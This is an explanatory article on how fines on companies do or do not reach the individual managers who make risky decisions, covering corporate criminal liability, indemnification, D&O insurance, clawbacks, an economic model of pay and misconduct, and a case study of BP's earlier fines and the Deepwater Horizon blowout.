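# Large corporate penalties and individual decision-making: BP, Purdue Pharma, Volkswagen, Boeing and AI developers

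## How is a fine on a company supposed to change what its people decide?

When people working for a company break the law or cause serious harm, the company often pays a criminal fine, a civil penalty, a forfeiture of profits, a settlement or an award of damages. The term *firm-level penalty* covers all of these payments, which come from the company and not from any person. Governments impose such penalties to punish, to compensate victims and to make further harm less likely. People make all of a company's decisions, so a penalty on the company can prevent harm only if it changes what some of those people decide.

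Large penalties against four companies illustrate how hard it is to change employees' decisions by fining their employer. BP paid after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil well blowout, Purdue Pharma over its marketing of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, Volkswagen over software that cut diesel emissions only during tests, and Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner. Fining an AI developer for neglecting safety would present the same difficulty.

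### Why the law punishes companies at all

*No Soul to Damn* (1981), by the law professor John Coffee, takes its title from an old complaint by Lord Thurlow, an English Lord Chancellor, that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". American and German law deal with this problem in opposite ways.

In the United States, a company is criminally liable if a director, employee or agent broke the law within the scope of their duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. This doctrine is called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). According to the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, which federal prosecutors follow when deciding whether to charge a company, a company policy against the conduct is no defence, and the company need not have gained anything. In a 1985 case, Automated Medical Laboratories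 argued that the employee at fault had acted out of personal ambition, but the appeals court upheld the company's conviction because his advancement depended on the company doing well.

Under German law, a company cannot commit a crime, because guilt requires the capacity to recognise that an act is wrong and to act on that recognition, which a legal entity lacks (Albrecht vom Kolke, Good and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Set to Quadruple Maximum Corporate Fines and Codify Statutory Sentencing Criteria*). Authorities can instead impose an administrative fine when someone in a managerial position commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches the company. A manager's failure to supervise staff can be enough. The law caps the punitive part of the fine at €10 million for intentional crimes and €5 million for negligent ones. Prosecutors reach larger totals by adding forfeiture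 of the economic benefit, which has no cap. In June 2018, the Braunschweig prosecutor imposed a €1 billion sanction on Volkswagen, of which only €5 million was the punitive part. A government bill would raise the caps to €40 million and €20 million, but it had not become law as of 31 August 2026, according to a law firm's note (SZA, 2026, *Reform of Corporate Fines*).

In *Criminally Bad Management* (2017), the law professor Samuel Buell argues that individual criminal liability seldom fits senior managers. It usually requires a specific act and a guilty state of mind, and more senior managers tend to know less about the particular hazard. His clearest example is General Motors, which fitted some models with an ignition switch so weak that a knock from the driver's leg could turn off the engine and disable the airbag. The defect probably killed about 124 people. One engineer had corrected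 the design without documenting the change, which misled the company's own investigators. But lawyers and managers also missed the fault through nearly nine years of lawsuits, and nobody told even the general counsel. Prosecuting the engineer would have left most of these failures unaddressed. Buell thinks liability for the company partly fills that gap, though he calls it a second-best measure and admits that the evidence is uncertain.

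Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that a company facing punishment has an incentive to watch its employees, report offences and hand over the people responsible. Outsiders would struggle to find those people without the company's help.

An American criminal case against a company can end in a conviction after trial, but several kinds of deal are also available, and the differences matter in the cases that follow:

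- In a *plea agreement* the company admits guilt and takes a criminal conviction.
- In a *deferred prosecution agreement* (DPA) prosecutors file a charge but suspend it, and drop it if the company meets set terms for a set period.
- In a *non-prosecution agreement* (NPA) prosecutors agree not to pursue a charge at all if the company meets the terms.

The Department of Justice describes deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements as a third option between indicting a company and declining to charge it, suitable where a conviction would seriously harm people who had no part in the crime. Under its guidance, no deal with a company should protect any individual from criminal liability, except in extraordinary circumstances or under an approved leniency policy. In principle, prosecutors can therefore still charge the managers after a company settles.

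### From the penalty to the decision

A penalty can deter later misconduct at the company that paid it, which is called *specific deterrence*, and among people at other companies who hear about it, which is called *general deterrence*. According to the Department's guidance, prosecuting a company may change its culture, and when misconduct is common across an industry, other companies are likely to correct their conduct as soon as prosecutors charge one of them.

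For either effect to occur, a penalty has to travel a fairly long way:

1. Someone detects the harm and traces it to the company.
2. The company pays.
3. The cost reaches some person's pay, shares, job or liberty.
4. That person is one of those who made the risky decision.
5. People in that position expected all this when they chose.

Coffee sets out a simple formula that economists use to relate the size of a fine to the chance of detection. Let *G* be the gain from an offence, *p* the probability that the authorities catch and convict the offender, and *F* the fine. The expected punishment is *p* × *F*, and the offence is no longer worthwhile only when this exceeds *G*. If the gain is $1 million and the chance of conviction is 25%, the fine has to exceed $4 million. If the chance is 8%, it has to exceed $12.5 million, which a company worth $10 million cannot pay. Once *G*/*p* is larger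 than everything the company owns, no fine can deter the offence, whatever the statute allows. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap".

He expected the trap to be common because many corporate offences are easy to hide. People who use a toxic product, for example, may never learn what made them ill. Economists had mostly studied price-fixing, which is a misleading example because it is harder to hide. It takes several companies, and many of their employees know about it.

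The trap looks less important for the largest companies today. In 1981 Coffee doubted that more than a few corporations, if any, could pay a fine of $100 million, and the Volkswagen sanction was roughly ten times that. By 2022 he worried instead that companies can absorb even record fines as a cost of doing business, and he reports that such fines seldom move their share prices.

A company may pay far less than the law allows. In the electrical-equipment cartel of the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, or about 0.1% of its total profit. Coffee argues that judges hold back because they can see who a heavy fine would hurt. In his later article, he blames low fines on deferred prosecution agreements, non-prosecution agreements and sentencing discounts given for compliance programmes that had already failed to prevent the offence.

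A fine on a company is supposed to influence individual employees through the company's own discipline. Economists such as Richard Posner argue that a properly motivated company will police its staff by installing controls and punishing employees whose conduct exposes it to fines. Coffee doubted this because employees can hide some misconduct from their employer as easily as from the state, and because a company has little reason to look hard for misconduct if the state cannot penalise it enough.

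*Pass-through* is the share of a company's penalty that a decision-maker bears through pay, shares, job or liberty. It can be small. In a hypothetical case, a manager owns one ten-thousandth of a company's shares, and the company has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 billion. The company's expected cost is $100 million. If the fine would lower the company's market value by $1 billion, the manager would lose $100,000 when it was imposed, so the manager's expected loss is $10,000. A $50,000 bonus for finishing on schedule is worth five times as much. A serious threat of dismissal or prison would greatly change that comparison.

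Pass-through can also be lower than share ownership suggests, because companies often promise to cover their managers' legal costs or buy insurance for them. *Clawbacks*, in which a company recovers pay that a manager has already received, can increase pass-through. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to check whether a company has clawback terms and whether it has tried to use them.

A fine has to influence the people who make the decisions, and in 1981 Coffee argued that these were mostly middle managers. In a large decentralised company, headquarters sets a profit target and lets each division decide how to meet it. Coffee imagines a manager who faces a 50% chance of dismissal for obeying the law and missing the target, and a 40% chance that the authorities catch the company if the manager breaks the law. A 40% risk would deter the company, but the manager may well take it to keep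 the job, since someone else would be convicted. Coffee concedes that he deliberately exaggerated this picture and that many companies accept excuses for a missed target.

Buell puts more emphasis on senior managers, arguing that those who reward earnings and neglect compliance help to produce offences. The two accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that penalties can fail to influence decision-makers at either level. Punishing a middle manager may leave the person who set the target unaffected, and a loss at headquarters may never reach the employee who cut corners. Coffee cited a *Fortune* survey which found that chief executives were seldom personally implicated in corporate crime, but this is weak evidence either way, because the result would be the same whether they were blameless or merely well insulated. It seems safer to count as a decision-maker anyone whose choice raised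 or lowered the risk, whatever their rank, including owners and directors.

The threat of a fine works only on people who have it in mind when they decide. Nobody knows the true odds of detection for corporate crime, so the effect of the threat depends heavily on how willing people are to take risks. Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which businessmen made riskier decisions in small groups than alone, which is how companies make most of their decisions (he also cites a critical review of that research). Safety offences often involve a judgement call, and an engineer or manager who sincerely believes that a shortcut is acceptable will not consider the fine for it. Penalties can also arrive years after the decision, when the people who made it may have collected their bonuses and left.

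### The people who pay without having chosen

If the decision-makers don't bear the cost of a fine, other people do. Coffee called this the "overspill" problem and described four levels of it, each in his view worse than the one before. Shareholders lose first, as their shares fall in value. Bondholders and other creditors then hold claims on a riskier company. If the penalty is large enough to threaten solvency, the company cuts costs and lays off workers who gained nothing from the offence. Finally, where competition is weak, the company can raise its prices and pass the penalty on to customers, who may be the people the law was meant to protect.

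An economist could object that a fine is a sunk cost. A factory that made money before the fine still makes money afterwards, so the fine gives the company no reason to close it. Coffee replied that real companies keep marginal operations for years and cut them in a crisis, and that banks hesitate to lend to a company with a fresh conviction. This seems right for a company close to financial trouble. It is less convincing for a very profitable one, where shareholders probably bear most of the loss.

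Coffee has partly changed his mind about whether those shareholders are innocent. In a 2022 article, he notes that institutions hold on average more than 70% of the shares in large American public companies, and that the three biggest asset managers alone hold over 23%. A handful of such investors could combine to discipline managers by replacing a board, but they seldom try, because they own shares in thousands of companies and a fine on any one of them hardly affects their returns. The Department of Justice's view is that almost every conviction of a company hurts third parties, and that this alone is no reason not to prosecute, especially where shareholders profited from widespread crime.

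### What to ask of a case

A penalty cannot have influenced a decision that people made before it. This is easy to forget when a disaster that led to a huge fine is cited as proof that fines don't work. BP's payments for Deepwater Horizon cannot explain why people on the rig acted as they did in April 2010, but earlier penalties on BP or other companies could have influenced them. Each case therefore needs to be tested for what effect earlier penalties had on the original decision and what effect the new penalty had on later ones.

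Neither test isolates the effect of the fine. A second offence shows that the first penalty didn't prevent it, but the company might have committed more offences without that penalty. A decade without another offence may be due more to a new regulator, new managers or a change of product than to the fine. General deterrence is even harder to observe because it consists of offences that people at other companies did not commit, and nobody has a reliable count even of the offences they did commit.

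Four questions make the cases comparable:

- **Who decided, and what did they know?** Without names, or at least positions, nobody can say whether a penalty reached the right people.
- **Who paid?** The announced total may include sums that the company never paid, or that came from insurers or from shareholders who bought in later.
- **Whom did prosecutors charge?** The rank of the defendants matters as much as their number, and a charge is not a conviction.
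- **What changed?** New compliance departments and codes of conduct are easy to announce. Better evidence is a later decision in which someone accepted delay or expense to lower a risk, and would probably not have done so before.

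## How can a company stop a penalty from reaching its managers?

Another hypothetical manager has even less to lose from a fine than the one with the $50,000 bonus. This manager owns 0.01% of the company's shares and will earn a $200,000 bonus for finishing a project on schedule. Skipping a round of safety tests would keep the project on schedule but create a 2% chance of an accident that brings a $2 billion fine several years later. The company's expected loss is $40 million, and the manager's part of it is $4,000, a fiftieth of the bonus. The fine would have to exceed $100 billion for the manager's expected loss on the shares alone to outweigh the bonus.

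The company created much of this gap when it set the bonus. It also decides how many shares the manager gets, whether to pay for the manager's lawyers, which insurance to buy and whether to ask for the bonus back after an accident. A company that profits from risky or illegal conduct could use these decisions to protect the people who carry it out.

### How pay can weaken a fine

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, set out a mathematical model of how this could happen, which they last revised in May 2026. Their imaginary company has one manager and two activities. One activity benefits society and the other harms it, and both make money. If x_b is the level of the beneficial activity and x_h the level of the harmful one, the company's profit in their main numerical example is:

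profit = 4√x_b + 3√x_h − any fine on the company

The square roots mean that each extra unit of an activity earns less than the one before. The two levels can't add up to more than 1, because the company has limited resources. The harm to society is 15√x_h. (All the units are arbitrary.)

The company chooses the share α of the profit that the manager receives. Each unit of work takes effort that the manager counts as a loss of 0.01, so a manager on a fixed salary would do no work. The company cannot write the harmful activity into the contract, because no court would enforce a promise to break the law, but the profit share already gives the manager a reason to do it. The manager expands each activity until another unit would add no more than 0.01 to their pay. For the harmful activity, that happens when √x_h = 3α/0.02.

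With no fine, the company does best by setting α at 0.4%. The manager then chooses 0.64 of the good activity and 0.36 of misconduct, which together use all the company's capacity. The resulting harm is 9.00.

Suppose the government imposes a variable fine of 0.4√x_h on the company, so that misconduct earns at a rate of 2.6 instead of 3. If the company keeps α unchanged, the manager cuts misconduct to 0.27 and harm falls to 7.80. (The paper gives 0.26 and 7.65, but its own formula gives 0.27 and 7.80.) However, the manager also leaves 9% of the company's capacity idle, which hurts shareholders. If the company raises α to 0.42%, the manager returns to full effort, but some of that effort goes into misconduct, so harm rises to 8.17.

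| | Manager's share of profit | Good activity | Misconduct | Profit after fine | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | 0.40% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 5.00 | 9.00 |
| Fine of 0.4, same pay | 0.40% | 0.64 | 0.27 | 4.55 | 7.80 |
| Fine of 0.4, adjusted pay | 0.42% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4.77 | 8.17 |

The company has undone about a third of the fall in harm. The net loss to society is proportionally smaller, because the good activity grows too. With that activity valued at 6√x_b, as in the paper, the change in pay leaves society 0.14 worse off overall, compared with a gain of 1.20 from the fine. A fine rate of 3 or more would end the misconduct, whatever value of α the company chose.

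A fixed fine can leave a company's conduct unchanged. Suppose the company owes a flat 0.25 whenever misconduct exceeds a legal limit of 0.05. Obeying the limit would reduce profit from 5.00 to 4.57, a loss of 0.43, so the company pays the fine and carries on as before, with harm still at 9.00. The fine also gives it no reason to reduce its misconduct partway, because the amount is the same however far it exceeds the limit.

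With a looser limit of 0.2, obeying would cost the company only about 0.08, so it would obey, and harm would fall to about 6.7. The stricter limit therefore leads to more harm than the looser one when the fine is the same. The obvious remedy is a bigger fine, since anything above 0.43 would make the company obey the strict limit.

### Paying the manager's fine

A fine on the manager personally is much harder to offset through pay. With the limit at 0.05, Admati and colleagues consider a fixed fine of 0.04 on the manager, which is twice what the manager earns. The company can only reward misconduct by giving the manager a larger share of all its profit, so it would have to raise α from 0.4% to about 9.3% to make misconduct worthwhile again. That would cost shareholders about 0.44, which is more than the 0.43 the company earns from the misconduct, so it would do better to obey. A fine of 0.25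 on the company was not enough to produce this result.

All this depends on the manager paying the fine personally. Under *indemnification*, a company promises to cover its managers' legal costs, settlements or fines. Although this fine is large for a manager, covering it would cost shareholders just 0.04, and the misconduct would continue.

American law often lets a company pay its managers' penalties. Delaware's rules matter most, because many large American companies are incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a company may cover a manager's legal costs, judgments, fines and settlements if the manager acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, the manager must also have had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. A conviction alone does not create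 a presumption that the manager failed to meet these conditions. Directors who are not parties to the case can decide whether the manager met them, so colleagues often decide. The company may also pay legal bills as they arise, in return for the manager's promise to repay them if found not to qualify.

Companies routinely use these powers. Admati and colleagues quote Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has agreed to indemnify each of its directors and executive officers as far as Delaware law permits.

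A company cannot indemnify directors or officers for acting in bad faith, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Legal and Practical Limits on Indemnification and Advancement in Delaware Corporate Entities* (2018). It also cannot reimburse them for settling a *derivative suit*, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. The managers owe the settlement money to the company, so reimbursement would return it to them.

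A company can use insurance to avoid many of the limits on indemnifying its managers. It normally buys *directors' and officers' insurance*, which covers claims against its directors and managers. Delaware lets a company buy this insurance even for liabilities that it could not lawfully indemnify. According to Blank Rome's *Del. Passes Legislation Approving Use of Captive Insurance for Non-Indemnifiable D&O Loss*, even very large companies have often bought "Side A" policies for this purpose. When these policies became expensive, Delaware changed its law in 2022 so that a company could use a *captive insurer*, which it owns and funds.

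A captive policy has to exclude deliberate crimes, deliberate fraud and knowing violations of law, but only if a court establishes the wrongdoing in a final, unappealable judgment in the case against the manager. According to the synopsis of Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 203* (2021), which introduced the change, a captive policy could therefore pay to settle a case alleging deliberate fraud. It could also cover directors who failed to oversee the company properly, unless a court found that they knowingly caused it to break the law. The statute imposes the exclusion only on captive insurers, although Admati and colleagues describe it as if it bound all such insurance. With an outside insurer, the terms depend on the policy.

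The exclusion seldom applies because few cases reach a final judgment. It probably also gives both sides a reason to settle, since a manager who loses in court may lose the insurance cover too, and the people suing may then find that the manager can't pay them.

Indemnification and insurance also protect honest directors, who could otherwise be ruined by a groundless lawsuit. Without that protection, cautious people might refuse the job. Admati and colleagues accept this, and cite a model by the economists Wallace Mullin and Christopher Snyder in which indemnification is beneficial when the government sometimes prosecutes innocent managers. But a settlement looks much the same whether the manager was reckless or unlucky.

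Prosecutors charged no individual over two fatal disasters involving Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, although the company was convicted in both cases. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. A jury later convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law, and it was fined $3 million. In 2018 its poorly maintained electrical equipment played a major role in the Camp Fire, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter. It paid about $3.4 million for those deaths, the most the law allowed.

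A trust for the victims of several fires brought a civil suit against former PG&E executives and directors, alleging that they had neglected their duty to make sure the equipment wouldn't kill people. In September 2022 the Associated Press (2022) reported that they had agreed to pay $117 million, but the money came from insurers, as part of a $272 million deal described in Bloomberg Law's *PG&E's $272 Million Insurance Deal Nets $117 Million for Victims* (2022).

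The managers may never have had much of their own money at stake. The trust acquired its claims through PG&E's bankruptcy plan, which tied them to the available insurance, according to the trust's *Fire Victim Trust Reports $117 Million Settlement of PG&E Directors & Officers*. The settlement left about $99 million after legal fees and expenses, according to the trust's *Fire Victim Trust's Supplemental Notice of D&O Settlement* (2023). The trust planned to use the settlement mainly for claims by federal agencies that had helped fight the fires.

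Insurers also paid Volkswagen €270 million for costs connected with its executives' legal problems, and paid all of a $237.5 million settlement on behalf of Boeing's directors. The managers may still have suffered penalties that insurance can't cover, such as losing their jobs or reputations or going to prison. Admati and colleagues doubt that concern for reputation deters much corporate misconduct, because it is so common. That argument is weak, since misconduct might be even more common if managers had no reputation to lose.

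### Taking the bonus back

Clawbacks are meant to do the opposite of indemnification. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted the main American rule on them, Rule 10D-1, in October 2022, twelve years after Congress called for it. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) explains that a public company must have a policy for recovering incentive pay from current and former executives if the company restates the figures used to set that pay. The rule also forbids the company to insure or indemnify executives against the loss, according to The D&O Diary's *Insurance Implications of the SEC's New Compensation Clawback Rules* (2022). Executives can still buy their own insurance against it.

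So the SEC has blocked the cheapest way in the model for a company to shield its managers, but only for errors in the accounts. If a company takes a fatal risk and reports its profits correctly, its executives owe nothing under the rule. In the invented example, the manager met the schedule and would keep the $200,000 even after the accident.

Companies rarely used clawbacks when they were voluntary. Christensen, Gabrielsen and Peterson (2020), in *Where are the Clawbacks?*, found thousands of restatements between 2004 and 2019 but almost no recoveries of executive pay. The SEC's rule did not immediately change this. About 250 companies ticked the relevant box in their annual reports in 2024, but only two tried to recover any pay, according to figures from the analyst Olga Usvyatsky cited in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025). In a sample of about 30 explanations, just over half the companies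 said the restatement had not affected the measures used to set bonuses.

Clawbacks have since become somewhat more common. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2026) summarises a survey by Mark Borges of the pay consultancy Compensia. The survey found 118 companies that had reported on whether they needed to recover pay. Nineteen needed to, and they had recovered a total of $9.8 million so far, in individual amounts from $2,900 to $3.8 million. These sums are small compared with the penalties on large companies, but restatements are often minor and the rule recovers only the excess pay.

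A company can claw back pay in more situations than the SEC requires. Cooley PubCo's *Clawback policies exceeding SEC requirements* (2024) describes a survey in which 64% of companies could recover pay after fraud or misconduct, even without a restatement. Only 6% could do so after a failure of risk management, and another 6% after a failure to supervise, although these provisions are the most likely to cover a manager who ignored a safety problem.

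Boards can recover large sums when they want to. McDonald's got back $105 million from its former chief executive Steve Easterbrook, who allegedly lied to conceal sexual relationships with employees, and BP took back more than $40 million from Bernard Looney, according to Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements*. Both cases concerned the executive's personal behaviour, which had not made money for shareholders. Under the model, boards would be more reluctant to recover pay where the conduct had been profitable for the company.

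The SEC's rule also offers a rough test of whether companies adjust pay to protect managers from a new risk. If they did, pay should have risen or shifted from bonuses towards salary. Researchers who compared American public companies between 2019 and 2024 found neither change, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025). The University at Buffalo (2025), apparently describing the same study, reports that companies instead hired more accountants and paid more for audits.

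This is evidence against the idea that companies readily redesign pay to cancel out a penalty. But it comes from a favourable setting, because shareholders generally want accurate accounts. They may not want to stop conduct that raises profits.

### The case for fining the company anyway

Defenders of company liability expect responses such as better accounting. In the 1990s Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman, and separately A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, developed the argument that a company facing fines will police its own staff. If it has to pay for the harm they do, it gains from every dollar spent on monitoring that saves more than a dollar in expected penalties.

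On this view, a fine can work even if the manager owns hardly any shares. In the invented example, the board faces an expected loss of $40 million. It could spend $5 million on inspectors with the power to stop the project and cancel the bonus of any manager who skips a test. The manager would then risk $200,000 instead of $4,000. The company itself would raise the pass-through to protect its own money.

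Putting all the liability on individuals would not adequately replace corporate liability. Atkinson (2023) points out in *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure* that few employees could afford to compensate the victims of a corporate disaster, and many are protected from personal liability anyway. But a company can do little worse to an employee than dismiss them, so the state has reason to keep prison available too.

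In both the monitoring argument and the model of Admati and colleagues, the company does whatever makes the most money, so the two are less opposed than they seem. The company uses pay and supervision to prevent misconduct when the expected penalty is larger than the gain, and to maintain the profits from misconduct when the penalty is smaller.

Officials often reduce penalties when a company might struggle to pay them. Atkinson studied criminal fines on American organisations from 2002 to 2020 and found that courts had reduced them for this reason for about a fifth of solvent firms and 54% of financially distressed ones. When the chip maker Hynix pleaded guilty to price-fixing in 2005, the recommended minimum fine under sentencing guidelines was $268 million. It was fined $185 million, payable over five years without interest, partly because the Department of Justice accepted that a larger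 fine would endanger the company. At the time, Hynix's shares were worth $2.16 billion, and it had just made an operating profit of $310 million in one quarter.

Discounts for compliance programmes are more debatable. Companies that monitor their own conduct may uncover offences for which the state can fine them, so prosecutors offer lower fines to those that monitor and report. Admati and colleagues extend their model to test such discounts. Without a programme, the authorities have a 40% chance of detecting misconduct in each period. If the company adopts one, the chance rises to 60% and the company gets 40% off any fine. With a fine rate of 2, the company accepts the offer and nearly triples its misconduct while it lasts, because each period of misconduct has become more profitable. Expected harm rises from 7.1 to 8.7, even though the authorities catch the company sooner. If the law had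 required the same programme without a discount, harm would have fallen to 5.1.

However, when the fine rate is 1, the discount reduces harm from 13.1 to 10.9. The result depends on numbers that no prosecutor knows, so the model can't show whether discounts reduce harm in general. It does suggest that requiring a programme is better than giving a discount for one.

Hamdani and Klement (2008) argue in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that very harsh penalties can also weaken a firm's monitoring of its staff. They begin with Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that went out of business after its 2002 conviction for destroying documents about its client Enron. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. A large firm cannot prevent every offence, so if one offence is enough to destroy it, monitoring that only makes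 offences rarer may not be worth the money.

In a hypothetical example, a firm worth $1 billion has five offences a year on average and could halve that number by spending $100 million on monitoring. If each offence brings a $100 million fine, monitoring saves $250 million in fines and is well worth buying. If a single conviction destroys the firm, monitoring only reduces the chance of at least one offence from about 99% to 92%, assuming offences occur independently and the authorities catch them all. That reduction is worth about $75 million, less than the monitoring costs, so the firm would rationally do without it. Hamdani and Klement therefore prefer purely financial penalties, and would reserve criminal liability that threatens a firm's survival for widespread wrongdoing.

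### Does the model describe the four companies?

Admati and colleagues assume that the misconduct remains profitable after the fine. That assumption seems to fit several of the four companies poorly, because they lost far more than they could have gained from their misconduct.

The losses don't show that misconduct is unprofitable, though, because a bet can be worth taking and still end in disaster. In the invented example, the expected fine is $40 million, so skipping the safety tests is profitable on average if it saves the company $60 million. One such company in fifty would lose $2 billion and become famous, while the other forty-nine would attract no attention. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are discovered, so the famous cases probably give a misleading picture of how profitable misconduct is.

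A more serious problem is that the model has a single manager and no hierarchy, as Admati and colleagues acknowledge. They mention the bank Wells Fargo, where leaders set aggressive incentives and low-level employees responded by opening fraudulent accounts. In a company like that, the people who design the pay may know little about what it leads employees to do. The model also assumes that the manager knows the fine and its probability exactly.

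Some of the cases may therefore have a simpler explanation. A manager who sells their shares and leaves before the company is fined avoids the loss without the company's help. Holding back part of the bonus for several years or adopting a clawback that covers safety failures would address this.

Low perceived risk is harder to deal with. If the manager puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 50, the company's expected fine appears to be only $200,000, the same as the bonus. Even a manager who had to pay the $2 billion personally would see no clear reason to run the tests, so removing the insurance would change nothing. Someone with better information about the danger and the authority to stop the work might help.

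In other cases someone understands the danger but doesn't control the schedule, and the warning never reaches anyone who does. Monitoring could fix this if the company looked for bad news and rewarded the people who brought it. A fine gives the board a reason to set up such a system only if the board already suspects it is missing something.

Records of who knew what can help tell these explanations apart. If directors received a clear warning, weighed the cost of acting on it against the likely penalty and went ahead, the model fits well. If the warning never got past an engineer two levels below them, or if everyone who saw it sincerely believed the danger was remote, a larger fine would probably not have changed the decision.

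## Why did BP's earlier fines not prevent the Deepwater Horizon blowout?

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and ignited on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosions killed eleven people, and the well leaked for 87 days. At the time, BP was still bound by the terms of at least two earlier federal criminal cases, and probably a third.

In October 2007, BP agreed to settle three cases, according to the Department of Justice's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million in Environmental Crimes* (2007). One case concerned a March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 contract workers and injured more than 170 other people. BP's refining subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to a felony, pay a $50 million fine and serve three years' probation. It admitted that since 1999 it had ignored or never established several legally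 required procedures for keeping equipment sound and starting it up safely.

BP's Alaskan subsidiary pleaded guilty over a March 2006 spill of more than 200,000 gallons of oil from a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay. Investigators found about six inches of sediment in the 34-inch-wide pipe. The subsidiary paid $20 million, including a $12 million fine, and received three years' probation.

BP's largest payment, about $303 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, was for a scheme to corner the propane market, not for a safety failure. It was more than four times what BP paid for the refinery explosion and the pipeline spill together. Prosecutors charged four former traders over the propane scheme, and a fifth had already pleaded guilty, but they announced no charges against individuals over the explosion or the spill.

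A judge sentenced the Alaskan subsidiary on 29 November 2007, according to WaterTech Online's *British Petroleum Exploration (Alaska) pleads guilty to violation of Clean Water Act* (2007). The subsidiary's probation was due to last until late 2010 unless it earned an early release by meeting targets such as replacing similar pipelines. A court was still reviewing the Texas City plea in February 2009, according to the Department of Justice's *BP Products to Pay Nearly $180 Million to Settle Clean Air Violations*, so the probation in that case can't have run its full course by the blowout in April 2010.

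These fines were small compared with the cost of deepwater drilling. By 9 April 2010 the Macondo well was 54 days late and about $60 million over budget, an overrun larger than BP's criminal fine for 15 deaths. Each extra day cost BP roughly another $1 million.

Texas City cost BP more than the fine, though. Federal fines over process safety at the refinery eventually reached about $137 million, and BP carried out about $1.4 billion of corrective work, according to the Department of Justice. This response was substantial, but it took place mainly at the refinery, and a different subsidiary with different managers drilled Macondo.

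### The lesson of Texas City

After the refinery explosion, BP set up and paid for an independent review at the urging of the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. Former secretary of state James Baker led the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. Its main finding concerned the difference between personal safety, which covers injuries such as slips and falls, and *process safety*, which covers fires, explosions and toxic releases. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, BP had become much better at preventing injuries and had taken this as evidence that its refineries were safe.

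An injury rate gives almost no information about the risk of an explosion, because a plant can go years without one while its equipment deteriorates. BP therefore needed to measure the condition of its safeguards directly.

By 2009, BP's safety figures for the Gulf of Mexico only partly covered the risk of major accidents. The Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes the "Maroon Book", a set of safety figures for BP's managers there. The 2009 edition recorded no deaths and no injuries that caused a BP employee to miss a day's work. It also counted leaks, which was an improvement on injury rates alone, but it gave no figures for overdue inspections, completed assessments of major accident risks or action taken on those assessments. A related quarterly report to senior executives and the board set no targets, so directors had nothing to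 compare the results with.

### Who decided what at Macondo

BP designed the well and directed the work. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. BP's senior representatives on board were two well site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine. They worked with BP engineers on shore, including John Guide, the wells team leader in Houston.

Drillers keep oil and gas out of an unfinished well by filling it with a dense fluid called mud. Oil and gas push in if the mud is too light, but the rock cracks and the mud escapes if it is too heavy. At Macondo the range of safe mud weights had almost disappeared, so BP stopped short of its planned depth. It then had to line the well with steel casing, seal the bottom with cement and replace much of the mud with seawater, so that the rig could leave and another could come later to start production.

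After a trial without a jury, Judge Carl Barbier examined these steps in his *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014). The table gives his conclusions on the main decisions.

| Decision | Who made it | What BP gained or saved | Role in the blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill a last 100 feet with little or no safety margin | BP | Full access to the oil reservoir | First link in the chain |
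| Use one continuous length of casing | BP engineers and operations staff | Some initial cost | None |
| Fit 6 centralisers, which hold the casing in the middle of the hole, instead of 21 | Guide, with engineering team leader Greg Walz | Less risk of the casing getting stuck | None |
| Pump the cement without checking a suspect valve | Guide, on shore | The time for a further check | Contributing cause |
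| Skip a survey of the finished cement | Guide, on shore | About $530,000 and 10 to 12 hours | Substantial cause |
| Put leftover sealing material between the mud and the seawater | BP, at a contractor's suggestion | The cost of disposal and of new fluid | Caused a false reading |
| Accept a failed pressure test | Kaluza and Vidrine, with Transocean's crew | The time to repeat the test | Substantial cause |

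The evidence that BP chose the well's casing to save money is poor, though the choice became a standard example of the company's cost-cutting. Engineers debated the alternatives at length, and cost was only one of several considerations. The oil and gas also came up the inside of the casing, where the alternative design would have made little difference.

The decision to use six centralisers is a similar case. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, wrote of it, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, a presidential inquiry, printed the line at the head of a chapter. But Guide and Walz's reason for the decision was that they believed extra centralisers might fall off and jam the casing halfway down. Barbier found that using too few did not cause the cement to fail, although BP knew that it made a bad cement job more likely.

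Barbier called the decision to drill the last 100 feet dangerous and attributed it to profit. The drilling left the rock so fragile that debris collected in the well and clogged a valve near the bottom of the casing. On 19 April the crew needed nine attempts, and about five times the recommended pressure, to get mud flowing through the valve. The pressure then fell much lower than expected. Kaluza suspected that something had broken and discussed it with Guide, who told him to pump the cement. Barbier concluded that the casing had broken below the valve and that most of the cement had therefore gone to the wrong place.

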